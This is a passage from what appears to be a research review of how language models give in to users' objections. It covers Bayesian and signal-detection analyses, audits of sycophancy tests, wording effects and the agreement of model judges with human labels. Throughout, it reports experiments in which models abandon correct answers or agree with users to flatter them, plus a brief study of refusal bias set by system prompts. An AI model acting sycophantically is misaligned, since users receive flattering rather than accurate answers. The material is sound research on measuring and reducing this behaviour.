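Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, made the comparison with Bayes' rule possible by telling the model how reliable its adviser was. Most of their results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google:

1. The model chose between two latitudes for a city. The researchers computed its confidence from the probabilities of the option letters, after adjusting these to improve calibration.
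2. A second prompt described another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. This adviser, which did not really exist, agreed, disagreed or had its answer blanked out.
3. The second prompt either showed the model its own first answer or replaced it with "xx".
4. The model answered again, and the researchers compared its new confidence with the result from Bayes' rule.

The model changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence, although the answer gave it no new information about the city. With no advice, the model's final confidence was almost exactly what Bayes' rule required when the first answer was hidden, but 21 percentage points too high on average when it was visible.

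Kumaran and colleagues tested whether any visible answer would have this effect. When the prompt attributed the answer to a different model, Gemma switched answers about equally often whether that answer was shown (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). The extra confidence therefore seems to depend on the answer being the model's own.

The model also gave opposing advice too much weight. When its first answer was hidden, disagreement moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, compared with about 1.1 times for agreement. For example, if a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to about 63%. A drop 2.58 times as large would leave it at about 37%, and it would wrongly switch answers.

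An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so the model should ignore its advice. Yet the model usually switched its answer when such an adviser disagreed if its initial confidence was below 77%. It usually switched below 92% confidence when the adviser was 60% accurate, and below 96% when the adviser was 70% accurate. By Bayes' rule, those two cut-offs should have been 60% and 70%.

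These two errors can offset each other. When the model saw both its own answer and opposing advice, its final confidence was only 8.6 points too high on average, compared with 30 points too low when its answer was hidden. A tester who looked only at the first condition might conclude that the model weighed advice fairly well.

GPT-4o showed both biases too. OpenAI's o1-preview also tended to keep an answer it could see, but the researchers could not get the probabilities needed to check how it weighed advice. Kumaran and colleagues doubt that sycophancy alone explains the results, because a sycophantic model should also give too much weight to agreement. The adviser in the prompts was another model, so the experiment doesn't show how these models weigh a user's opinion.

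### Moving closer to the rational answer by accident

Many questions that people ask chatbots have no answer key, and users seldom come with an accuracy rate. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, check instead whether a model's own probabilities fit together. The model states how likely an outcome X is, how likely some evidence E would be if X were true, and how likely E would be if X were false. These three numbers determine what it should believe after learning E:

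P\*(X | E) = P(E | X) · P(X) / [P(E | X) · P(X) + P(E | not X) · P(not X)]

The researchers then ask for the probability of X given E in three versions of the prompt. One mentions no opinion, one says that a named person believes X, and one says that the user believes X. Comparing the last two shows how the answer changes when the opinion is the user's own. The tasks are to predict how a conversation will end, whether an action is moral and whether a culture would accept it.

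All six small or mid-sized models that gave usable comparisons moved further towards X when the user held the opinion than when the named person did. The extra shift would turn 50% into about 76% in Llama 3.2 1B, but only about 52% in GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o-mini responded mostly to the opinion itself, since the named person's view moved it about four times as much as the switch from that person to the user did.

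Shifting towards the user's opinion sometimes improved the model's answer. Suppose a model's own numbers imply 75%, but it says 60% because it has given the evidence too little weight. If the user's opinion moves the answer to 72%, the answer is closer to the right figure, but the model has not weighed the evidence any better. Atwell and colleagues write that social pressure pushes a stubborn model towards the rational answer "by accident". They measured error as the root mean square distance from P\*, on a scale where 1 is certainty. In GPT-4o-mini, the user's opinion reduced the error by 0.104 where the model had moved too little and raised it by 0.097 where it had moved too far. These effects largely offset each other, so the error over all cases fell by only 0.012.

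Part of this pattern arises because the researchers looked at cases in which the user's opinion had raised the model's probability. Raising a probability that was already too high must increase the error. The reductions in error are more informative, because the model could have overshot when its probability started too low.

A larger problem is that P\* leaves out the user's opinion, so this measure of error treats the opinion as worthless. Someone who took part in a conversation may well know how it is likely to end, so a sensible model would move beyond P\*. The comparison with a named person only partly solves this, because the user may know more than a stranger.

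Where the researchers had correct answers, they used them to recalibrate each model's starting probability. Doing only this made the model's beliefs less consistent with each other. Consistency improved when they also adjusted the model's final probability by the same odds ratio.

### Resistance that blocks valid corrections

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that conceding to a user on a factual question is one case of a general and useful process, in which a model revises its answers in response to whatever its prompt contains. In their view, sycophancy is the error of giving too much weight to a user's unsupported assertion.

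One study tested two frontier models from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on multiple-choice questions that the models had already answered correctly. Each prompt included a claim supporting a plausible wrong option. The models adopted this option far more often when an expert or a reference work supported it than when the user did. They also adopted it more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. When the user and a more credible source supported two different wrong options, models that changed their answer mostly followed the source.

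Models still followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. To test whether they were seeking the user's approval, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's claim had about the same effect in both cases. This is evidence against the idea that the models agreed strategically to please whoever would see the answer. They may still have agreed out of habit, because training that rewarded agreement could have taught them to agree even when no user would see the reply.

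If concession and useful updating are the same process, reducing one could reduce the other. Shapira and colleagues checked this with a set of questions in which the model was right and the claim was wrong half the time, and the reverse was true the other half. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's answer 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic, but it was also far less willing to accept an answer from an expert or a textbook. These averages combine helpful and harmful changes, so they don't show which model ended up with more correct answers.

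System prompts that warned models against deferring to the user lowered both rates. The sizes of the two drops had a correlation of 0.87 across the frontier models and 0.90 for two small open models, where the researchers also tried adjusting the models' internal states.

They then looked for a shared cause inside those open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Of the billions of weights (the numbers a model learns in training), they set to zero 1,000 that contributed most to sycophantic answers and little to ordinary ones. The models conceded less to users and performed about as well as before on general tests, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from such sources, about a third of the chosen weights were the same. When they repeated the original selection with new examples, 70% to 85% were the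 same, so conceding to users and accepting claims from reliable sources depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) found a similar drawback after training. They measured how often models dropped correct answers when a user merely disagreed, and how often the models fixed wrong answers after reading a note with relevant evidence. They then used direct preference optimization to train small open models to keep correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking test, this cut Llama-3.1-8B's rate of dropping correct answers by 32.9 percentage points. But its rate of fixing wrong answers also fell, by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 48.9 points when the user presented it as their own view.

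The training did not always make models worse at using evidence. On questions about lesser-known people and works, it cut bad concessions by 41.9 points and raised the rate of valid corrections by about 10. Three of the four models became more resistant to pressure on all four question sets, but in nine of these twelve cases they became worse at using at least one form of the evidence, sometimes only slightly. Training on both kinds of example helped. On the fact-checking test, Llama then dropped correct answers 26.4 points less often than before any training and became no worse at using evidence. But each model still had at least one question set on which resistance to pressure and use of evidence did not both improve.

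### Telling right users from wrong ones

Signal detection theory combines a model's response to good and bad objections. Psychologists developed it for tasks such as deciding whether a faint tone has sounded, where a listener can score many hits simply by saying "yes" all the time. Let H be the share of conversations in which a model concedes when the user is right, and F the share in which it concedes when the user is wrong. Then

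d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how much more readily the model concedes to users who are right than to users who are wrong, and is 0 if it concedes equally often to both. The criterion, c, measures the model's overall reluctance to concede. A model that concedes to 84% of users who are right and 16% of those who are wrong has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. A model that concedes to 84% of both groups has a d′ of 0 and a c of −1.

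The formulas assume that each objection produces some level of conviction that the user is right, and that the model concedes when this conviction passes a threshold. Conviction varies across questions according to a normal distribution, whose mean is d′ standard deviations higher when the user is right than when the user is wrong. Moving the threshold raises or lowers H and F together without changing either distribution.

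Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, applied this method to GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and three sizes of Ministral 3. The questions covered law, health, business, computing, science and mathematics. For each model, the researchers kept up to 150 questions that it consistently answered correctly and up to 150 on which it consistently gave the same wrong answer. A scripted user then pushed a wrong answer on the first set and the correct answer on the second, with the same kinds of message. None of the messages contained an argument. This table shows the results for GPT-6 Luna Pro:

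| Kind of pressure | Conceded when user was wrong (F) | Conceded when user was right (H) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain disagreement | 2.8% | 39.5% | 1.628 | 1.080 |
| Claimed authority | 5.3% | 55.5% | 1.724 | 0.725 |
| Cited textbook | 14.0% | 69.7% | 1.580 | 0.280 |
| Repetition | 21.3% | 82.8% | 1.724 | −0.074 |

To avoid infinite values when a rate is 0% or 100%, the researchers added half a concession to each count and one conversation to each total. For claimed authority, this changes the two rates to about 5.6% and 55.4%, which gives

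d′ = 0.137 − (−1.587) = 1.724

c = −½ (0.137 − 1.587) = 0.725

The model's estimated ability to tell right users from wrong ones (d′) was the same under repetition as under claimed authority, but it was less reluctant to concede (c) under repetition. It also accepted many more valid corrections under repetition. An ordinary sycophancy test would report only F, and would find the model four times as sycophantic under repetition. The d′ estimates match to three decimals by coincidence, since both 95% intervals run from about 1.4 to 2.1. The repeating user also had up to five turns and the user claiming authority only three, which may explain part of the change in c.

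The acceptance rate for valid corrections is just as misleading on its own. Under claimed authority, Ministral 8B accepted 87.8% of valid corrections, far more than Luna Pro, but it also conceded to 66.0% of wrong users, giving it a d′ of only 0.745. The two GPT-6 models had d′ values between about 1.5 and 1.8 under all four kinds of pressure, while DeepSeek and the Ministral models stayed below 0.9. Llama conceded in at least 96% of conversations whether the user was right or wrong, which is too close to 100% to estimate either quantity reliably.

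(Basta and colleagues also tested the models as customer-support agents, an experiment that a later section covers.)

### Citations and instructions to demand evidence

The textbook citations named a book without giving its contents, so the models had nothing to check. The citations reliably lowered c in five of the seven models compared with plain disagreement. They also lowered d′ in DeepSeek and all three Ministral models, which became worse at telling right users from wrong ones. When users cited a book, DeepSeek conceded to 97.3% of those who were wrong and 92.7% of those who were right.

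This is surprising because the citations named real books when the user was right and invented ones when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised real textbooks should have had an advantage. Any benefit from a citation could therefore come either from recognising the book or from knowing the answer.

Basta and colleagues then tried a system prompt that told models to treat insistence, status or claimed expertise as a reason to re-check an answer, but to change it only if the check or a specific argument supported the change. They tested it on three models. These are the concession rates under claimed authority:

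| Model | Wrong users, before → after | Right users, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.7% → 0.7% | 60.8% → 31.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3% → 10.7% | 98.6% → 38.0% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 62.0% → 78.0% | 87.6% → 86.7% |

With the instruction, Llama almost stopped conceding to wrong users, but it also stopped making most of its valid corrections. The instruction reliably improved d′ only for Llama, and part of that gain came from moving its rates away from 100%, where d′ is hard to estimate. GPT-6 Luna became more reluctant to concede without getting better at telling who was right. Ministral 3B conceded to more wrong users than before.

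These results are not quite a fair test of the instruction. Models were told to respond to arguments and evidence, but the scripted users offered none. A model that kept its answer when a user merely asserted a different one was doing roughly what the prompt required, even if the user was right. Testing whether models given this instruction still change their answers when they should would require users who give good and bad reasons, much as Ma and colleagues' reference notes supplied evidence.

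A similar pattern appears when models decide whether to refuse a request. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with system prompts that prioritized refusing, answering, asking for clarification and other goals. Here d′ measures how well a model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. The type of prompt explained much more of the variation in response bias (c) than in d′ (partial η² of 0.286 against 0.080, on a scale from 0 to 1). The three frontier models in the study each responded to only 28 to 30 requests.

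### What the two standards assume

Under Bayes' rule, whether a model should change its answer depends on the evidence available at the time, whereas under signal detection theory it depends on the answer key. A model that accepts a well-supported claim that later proves false has updated correctly by Bayes' rule, but its F increases. Shapira and colleagues prefer the Bayesian view because a model can't consult the answer key, but they note that the numbers needed to apply Bayes' rule are usually unknown in conversation.

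The simple version of Bayes' rule used above also assumes that the user's evidence is independent of the model's. If both rely on the same mistaken web page, the user's agreement should add almost nothing to the model's confidence. If the user has seen something the model has not, such as a letter from their doctor, their disagreement can be stronger evidence than their overall accuracy suggests.

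The formulas for d′ and c assume that conviction varies equally when the user is right and when the user is wrong. Suppose instead that when the user is right, conviction has 1.5 times the standard deviation and an average two units higher. With a threshold of 1.5, the model concedes to 6.7% of wrong users and 63.1% of right ones, and the formula gives a d′ of 1.83. With a threshold of 0.5, the rates are 30.9% and 84.1% and d′ is 1.50, so measured sensitivity falls even though only the threshold changed.

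Basta and colleagues did not test this assumption. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested a similar one for three small open models, using their token confidence in right and wrong answers to factual questions. The spread of confidence differed between right and wrong answers in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. Those results are about confidence, so they may not carry over to concessions.

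Basta and colleagues' figures provide a rough check on the assumption that the four kinds of pressure differ only in c. If they do, plotting z(H) against z(F) should give a straight line, with a slope of 1 if the spreads are equal. The slope is about 1.0 for GPT-6 Luna Pro and 0.9 for GPT-6 Luna. These results fit the assumption, but each line is based on only four points with wide margins of error.

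Another difficulty is that H and F come from different questions, since a model can't be both right and wrong about the same one. A model's wrong answers may be easier to change than its right ones. When the user only asked for a double-check, without suggesting a correction, Ministral 8B changed 33.3% of its wrong answers and 4.0% of its right ones. Part of its d′ under pressure may therefore reflect which answers were easy to change. Each model was also tested only on questions it answered consistently, so the results may not apply where a model is unsure, as with the unsolvable puzzles in the previous section.

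Neither standard can be used to decide how reluctant a model should be to change its answer without knowing how often real users are right when they object. If they are right 10% of the time, Luna Pro's behaviour under claimed authority gives the right decision in about 91% of cases, compared with about 79% for its behaviour under repetition. If they are right half the time, the figures are about 75% and 81%, so its more yielding behaviour under repetition is better. These figures count every refusal to concede as keeping the original answer. The right level of reluctance also depends on how much harm comes from accepting a wrong objection or rejecting a valid one. A model that helps a pharmacist check doses might reasonably re-examine its answer after any objection, because ignoring a valid correction could do far more harm than a second look.

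## How the wording of a test alters sycophancy scores

In the experiment by Basta and colleagues, users who repeated an objection had more turns than users who claimed authority, so a difference in sycophancy scores between the two conditions could come from the kind of pressure or from the length of the conversation. This is a template confound, which occurs when the fixed wording of two conditions differs in more than the one feature the test is meant to compare. Running more conversations doesn't help, because they all have the same flaw. The tester has to add a condition that changes only the kind of pressure or only the length.

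### The audit of SycEval

SycEval's scripted user objects either after the model answers or beforehand, in the same message as the question. On mathematics questions, Fanous and colleagues found sycophancy in 61.75% of cases when the objection came first and 56.52% when it came after the answer. They attributed the difference to timing. They found no significant difference on medical questions.

The objections have four strengths, each adding something to the one before: a bare objection, a claim of expertise, a justification and an invented citation. *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, an audit from September 2026, found that at the two weaker strengths only the early objection names an answer. A user who objects afterwards can write "I think you are wrong", but one who objects in advance has to say what the answer should be. At these strengths, changing when the user objects therefore also changes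 whether the objection names an answer.

The auditors built the missing condition by adding "I think the answer is [X]" to the late objection. SycEval's original comparison then splits into two parts:

early − late unnamed = (late named − late unnamed) + (early − late named)

The first bracket isolates the effect of naming, and the second isolates the effect of timing. The auditors measured the follow rate, the share of replies that end with the answer the user asserted, whether or not that answer was right. They drew 20 replies per question at a temperature of 0.7, because a model that concedes in 20% of draws could seem never to concede if judged only by its most probable reply.

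| Model and format | Effect of naming an answer (points) | Effect of objecting early, answer named (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

In three of the five rows, timing has the opposite effect to the one SycEval reported, though two of those rows are for the same Llama model. For Llama's free-form replies, the original comparison gives 12.4 points more following when the objection comes early. Naming adds 26.8 points to that difference, and timing subtracts 14.4.

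The free-form figures average over all four strengths. For Llama, naming an answer added 49.5 points with the bare objection and 47.5 with the claim of expertise. At the two stronger levels, where the template already named an answer, it added only 5.9 and 4.3 points, and neither increase was significant.

Some of the naming effect comes from how the follow rate is defined, because when the user names no answer, a model that gives up its own can match the intended one only by guessing it. But on multiple-choice questions, Llama also abandoned its correct answers more often when the user named another (59.2% against 29.3%), so the need to guess doesn't explain the whole effect. For Qwen3-4B, naming an answer on multiple-choice questions raised the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 42.4%, while the share of right answers it abandoned stayed at 1% or 2%, so the effect came from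 accepting valid corrections. In the free-form test, however, naming an answer in the bare objection also made Qwen3-4B abandon more of its right answers (57.9% against 32.8%).

The reversed timing effect is less certain than the naming effect, because the matched conditions still differ in wording. The late objection says "I think you are wrong", while the early one in the free-form test says "I have seen it claimed that the answer is" X. A model might resist an anonymous claim more than a user's own opinion. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) offers some outside support for the reversal. It starts from the observation that models often defer to a user who challenges them in a follow-up message, but judge more reliably when they see the competing answers side by side.

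The audit can't say how much of SycEval's own gap came from naming. SycEval tested proprietary models, and the auditors tested three open ones with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A rough calculation suggests that the naming effect wouldn't have to be large, though. If the four strengths contributed equally and naming mattered only at the weaker two, then

5.23 = timing effect + ½ × naming effect

A naming effect of about 10.5 points would explain the whole gap on mathematics. The auditors found a larger effect in every model they tested, but SycEval counted every change between right and wrong answers rather than the follow rate, so the two scales aren't quite the same.

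### Where the formatting instruction goes

Software can grade replies only if they follow a fixed format, so test prompts include an instruction such as "Reply with only the single letter of your answer". The auditors moved this instruction from the user's objection to the original question. On 36 multiple-choice questions that both models answered correctly on their own, this change raised Qwen2.5-3B's concession rate by 19.0 points and lowered Qwen3-4B's by 7.8.

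The difference between those shifts has a p-value of 0.0059, so a difference this large would be very unlikely if position affected both models alike. It remains significant after correction for the auditors' six main comparisons, but not after correction for all 41. The auditors also reworded the instruction slightly when they moved it.

Their free-form test avoids the rewording by moving SycEval's request for a concise reply without changing its text. This lowered Llama's follow rate by 5.1 points. Nearly all of the drop came from questions Llama had answered correctly, where the share of answers it abandoned fell from 54.7% to 42.8%. Qwen3-4B's follow rate changed by 0.7 points, and a further test ruled out an effect larger than 4.5 points in either direction.

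The length of the replies may help explain the effect of the wording. In the multiple-choice test, Llama's median reply to the objection was a single character when the objection contained the instruction and 284 characters when the question did. In the longer replies, the model addressed the user's argument before it settled on an answer. Llama conceded 80.1% of the time with the instruction in the objection and 59.5% with no instruction, so replying briefly did not prevent it from conceding.

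In these data, the position of the instruction affected the gap between models more than their ranking. With the instruction in the objection, Qwen2.5-3B conceded in 33.2% of replies and Qwen3-4B in 7.8%, each on its own set of questions. With the instruction in the question, Qwen2.5-3B conceded in 47.5% of replies and Qwen3-4B in none.

The auditors recommend three checks before anyone publishes a sycophancy test:

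1. Naming: read the conditions side by side and see whether one names a candidate answer that another leaves out.
2. Position: check which message contains each instruction, as well as what the instruction says.
3. Direction: report changes towards the right answer separately from changes towards a wrong one.

Qwen3-4B's multiple-choice results show why the last check is needed. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a different test, similarly objects that SycEval's overall rate counts justified corrections together with giving in to mere pressure. The checks are still relevant to current work, because *Don't Blame The Preferences* uses SycEval's protocol with both timings.

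### Questions, assertions and pleas for reassurance

The wording varied by accident in the audit, but other researchers vary it on purpose to find out which features of a user's message lead a model to agree. For *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten assertions. Some assertions stated the claim flatly, some began "I believe" or "I am convinced", and some attributed the view to "the user". Half of them denied the claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied ten times to each of the 440 questions and assertions, and two model judges scored every reply from 0 to 15 for excessive agreement, flattery and three related faults.

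Sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher for users' assertions than for their questions, which scored close to zero. Among assertions, scores rose with the user's certainty, mostly between a flat statement (a coefficient of −0.14 in the statistical model) and a stated belief (0.72). They were only slightly higher for a conviction (0.82). Views written in the first person also scored higher than views attributed to "the user" (0.88 against 0.66).

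The gap between questions and assertions has its own confound. A question expresses no view, so the model has much less to agree with, and a rubric that penalises agreement with the user will almost automatically give the reply a low sycophancy score. This confound doesn't affect the comparisons among assertions, or the practical finding that telling the model to restate an assertion as a question before replying reduced the scores more than telling it to reply "without being sycophantic".

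Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, kept the situation constant and added one line about the user's state of mind. They took three sets of items from ELEPHANT and gave each item to nine open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters in eight versions: neutral, confident, hedged, asking for reassurance, citing other people's agreement, upset, mentioning that others disagree, and asking for an independent judgement. Each reply got a label of 1 if it was sycophantic and 0 if not. An item's sensitivity score is the average difference between the labels over all 28 pairs of versions. If m of the eight replies are sycophantic, that is

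sensitivity = m(8 − m) / 28

One reply that differs from the other seven gives a score of 0.25, and an even split gives the maximum, about 0.57. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 0.234 on a set of one-sided statements about other people, which is roughly what one differing reply per statement would produce.

The score ignores direction, so a model gets a higher one for obeying the request to judge independently. The effects of single cues are easier to interpret. Huang and colleagues also checked three cues on a subset of items, using two paraphrases of each. The table gives the change in the sycophancy rate from the neutral version, in percentage points.

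| Cue | Statements: original | Statements: paraphrases | Moral disputes: original | Moral disputes: paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for reassurance | +22.4 | +19.8 | +15.3 | +14.2 |
| Is upset | −0.8 | +1.4 | +5.2 | +6.1 |
| Asks for independent judgement | −19.6 | −18.2 | −4.2 | −2.9 |

The figure of 22.4 probably combines the effects of the user's belief and their need for reassurance. The neutral version doesn't say who believes the statement, while the plea for reassurance shows that the user does. Comparing the plea with the hedged version, in which the user also holds the belief, would isolate the effect of the need for reassurance.

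### The trouble with a neutral baseline

Most of these scores subtract a neutral condition, whose wording also affects the score. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. The models could reply only "Yes" or "No", and software read the replies without a model judge. The user favoured each of the two options in turn, which cancels the model's own preference. In each of three wordings, Parikh compared a neutral question with the same proposal followed by "right?" or "maybe?". The table shows how often the models agreed on average.

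| Neutral question | Neutral | "…, right?" | "…, maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

With the first wording, 35 models agreed significantly less when the user added "right?" and 8 agreed significantly more. With both options named, 14 agreed significantly less and 12 significantly more. With "Should I go with", 81 agreed significantly less and none significantly more. The same models look balanced in one version and strongly resistant to pressure in another, mainly because agreement with the neutral question ranged from 31% to 71% across the versions. Comparing "maybe?" with "right?" doesn't require a neutral question, and the result hardly depends on the wording. In every version, at least 102 models agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?".

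Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, also do without a neutral condition. They push the model towards a position in one prompt and away from it in another, and compute

S = log₁₀ [P(position, pushed towards) / P(position, pushed away)]

The calculation also adds a tiny constant to both probabilities to avoid dividing by zero. If a model takes the position 60% of the time in one case and 20% in the other, S is log₁₀ 3, or about 0.48. On moral disputes, the six models' averages ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. Scores generally rose with the user's certainty, but on contested public questions Claude Haiku 4.5 moved against users who sounded certain (−0.35).

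This seems to conflict with Parikh's finding that models agree more with a tentative user. Part of the explanation is that "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" is a weaker claim, so a model can say yes to it for either cat. Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less than at baseline with "right?" and 14 points more with "maybe?". The form of the request also matters. When users wrote "I've settled on Luna" and then asked the neutral question, agreement rose by an average of 24 points. It rose in 105 of the 106 models, including those that resisted "right?" most. A model that had learned to discount the user's wishes should have resisted the settled decision too.

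### How well model judges agree with people

Free-form replies need a grader, and the grader's instructions are one more piece of wording that can affect the score. Researchers usually check a model judge against human labels with Cohen's κ, which removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the audit of SycEval, four people labelled 48 replies as correct, incorrect or ungradable. The auditors excluded ten replies that the length limit had cut off. On the rest, the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, matched the majority label 82.9% of the time. Chance agreement was about 43%, so κ was 0.70, compared with an average of 0.63 between pairs of annotators. When the judge differed from the majority, it nearly always marked a correct reply as incorrect. This error was about equally common in every condition, so it should largely cancel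 out when conditions are compared.

A majority is easier to agree with than an individual, so the judge's higher agreement with the majority does not show that it was better than a person. Suppose three annotators are each right 84% of the time on a yes-or-no label and make independent mistakes. Their majority is right 93% of the time. A fourth such annotator would agree with that majority 79% of the time but with any one colleague only 73% of the time. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares its model judge with individual raters, which is fairer. The judge agreed with single human raters on 79.0% of labels marking which considerations a conversation covered, and the raters agreed with one another on 72.9%.

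Agreement between the judge and human annotators depends heavily on what the judge has to decide. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, reports a κ of 0.90 or higher on whether the model had given in, but only 0.28 to 0.48 on the type of drift in its reasoning. People agreed with each other no better on the type of drift. For open-ended advice, Huang and colleagues report a κ of 0.73 for their GPT-4-based judge, after excluding the 7.2% of cases that were unclear. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports 0.63 for GPT-4o with ELEPHANT's instructions for moral disputes, and *PersistBench* (2026) reports 0.54 on a sample of only 50.

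Graded scales are less reliable than yes-or-no labels. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Gemini models, five raters reached an average κ of 0.58 on whether a reply was sycophantic but only 0.21 on a score from 1 to 5. If people can't agree on the difference between a 3 and a 4, a judge's average of 3.4 means little by itself. The audit's judge agreed with the human consensus at a κ of 0.78, but the sample had just nine sycophantic replies, so the 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 1.

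Two model judges can also both miss the same sycophantic reply. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) reviewed 530 tutoring replies on which two model judges disagreed and classed 520 of them as sycophantic. It then checked 100 replies on which the judges agreed and found that both had wrongly passed 10 of them.

In the experiment by Dubois and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge consistently gave higher sycophancy scores than GPT-5 to the same replies. The gap between the two judges (1.44 on the scale of the statistical model) was almost as large as the gap between the tested models GPT-4o and GPT-5 (1.56). Scores from tests with different judges are therefore not comparable, even if each judge ranks the models sensibly.

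### Measurement error or part of the disposition?

Many sycophancy scores change with the wording of the test. This could mean that the tests are unreliable, or that they should measure this variation. Real users plead, insist, hedge and ask leading questions, and a model that agrees with anxious users but corrects calm ones has a definite disposition that a single average score would hide.

The first reading fits features that tell the model nothing about the user. The clearest case is the place of the formatting instruction, since a user's need for a correct answer doesn't depend on which message asks for a single letter. The reading also fits paraphrases of one cue, which changed no effect by more than 2.6 points in the study by Huang and colleagues. The effect of asking for reassurance is several times larger, so it can't be an accident of phrasing. On the statements, the effect of being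 upset (−0.8 or +1.4) can't be distinguished from zero. Testers can average over variation in formatting and paraphrase, as they would over repeated runs.

The second reading fits cues that people really use and that change the social meaning of a message, such as certainty, a plea for reassurance or a named answer. Averaging over these cues would discard information, so it is better to report a rate for each one and then weight the rates by how common the cues are in the intended use. If a fifth of an advice service's users asked for reassurance, and the effect were 15.3 points as in the moral disputes, a test with only neutral prompts would understate the service's sycophancy rate by about 3 points. None of these studies measured how common the cues are.

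On this view, the naming effect in the audit is a real feature of the models. The mistake lay in attributing it to timing.

Parikh's data allow a rough estimate of how much of the difference between models reflects a general tendency and how much is specific to the wording. A second run with the first wording ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.93), so random noise was small. The effect of "right?" under that wording correlated 0.79 with its effect when both options were named, and 0.56 with its effect under "Should I go with". Dividing by 0.93 to allow for noise, assuming all three wordings are equally reliable, gives about 0.85 and 0.60. Squaring these suggests that the first wording shares around 72% of the stable differences between models with one alternative and 36% with the other. So there is a general tendency, but a good part of what a single wording measures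 is specific to that wording.

A test whose wording never changes can also become misleading. Parikh suggests that if developers train models against requests ending in "right?", a test built on that tag will suggest the problem is fixed even though the models still give way to a tentative user. Newer models in five of six families resisted the tag more than older ones, though it isn't possible to tell from the study whether this kind of training was the cause. Parikh proposes keeping the test's design and drawing new phrasings for each release.

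The permitted replies can also make a model seem more inclined to agree than it is. When Parikh replaced "Yes" and "No" with the letters A and B, 48 of the 49 models that had clearly resisted "right?" still did so. But in the models that "right?" had made more likely to agree, much of the effect disappeared. It fell from 24 points to 6 in Phi-4 and from 16 to zero in Qwen-2.5-72B, which suggests that these models had mostly been showing a habit of answering "Yes".

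## Response bias in questionnaires given to models

The habit of answering "Yes" that Parikh found in Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5-72B is a response bias, because it has little to do with the question's content. Psychologists were studying such habits in people by 1950. These biases are most harmful in questionnaires, because someone who ticks "agree" for every item still gets a score for anxiety or kindness.

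### The case for human questionnaires

Researchers give models human questionnaires because the questions already exist, thousands of people have answered them, and software can score the answers. Most of this work measures the Big Five personality traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (proneness to worry and stress). Respondents typically rate statements about themselves from 1 to 5.

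*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) makes the most thorough case for giving personality questionnaires to models. The team, mainly from Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge, tested 18 models that are now old. They needed many respondents to calculate correlations, so they created 1,250 simulated ones from each model by combining 50 short self-descriptions, five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the scale. One self-description mentioned mushroom ravioli and a job in an animal shelter. Each simulated respondent completed a Big Five inventory of 300 items, another of 44 items, and 11 tests of related traits such as aggression and creativity.

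Scores for the same trait on the two inventories should correlate strongly (convergent validity). On average, that correlation should also exceed the correlations with other traits by at least 0.40 (discriminant validity).

| Model | Same trait, two inventories | Lead over other traits |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2 70B, without post-training | 0.00 | −0.02 |

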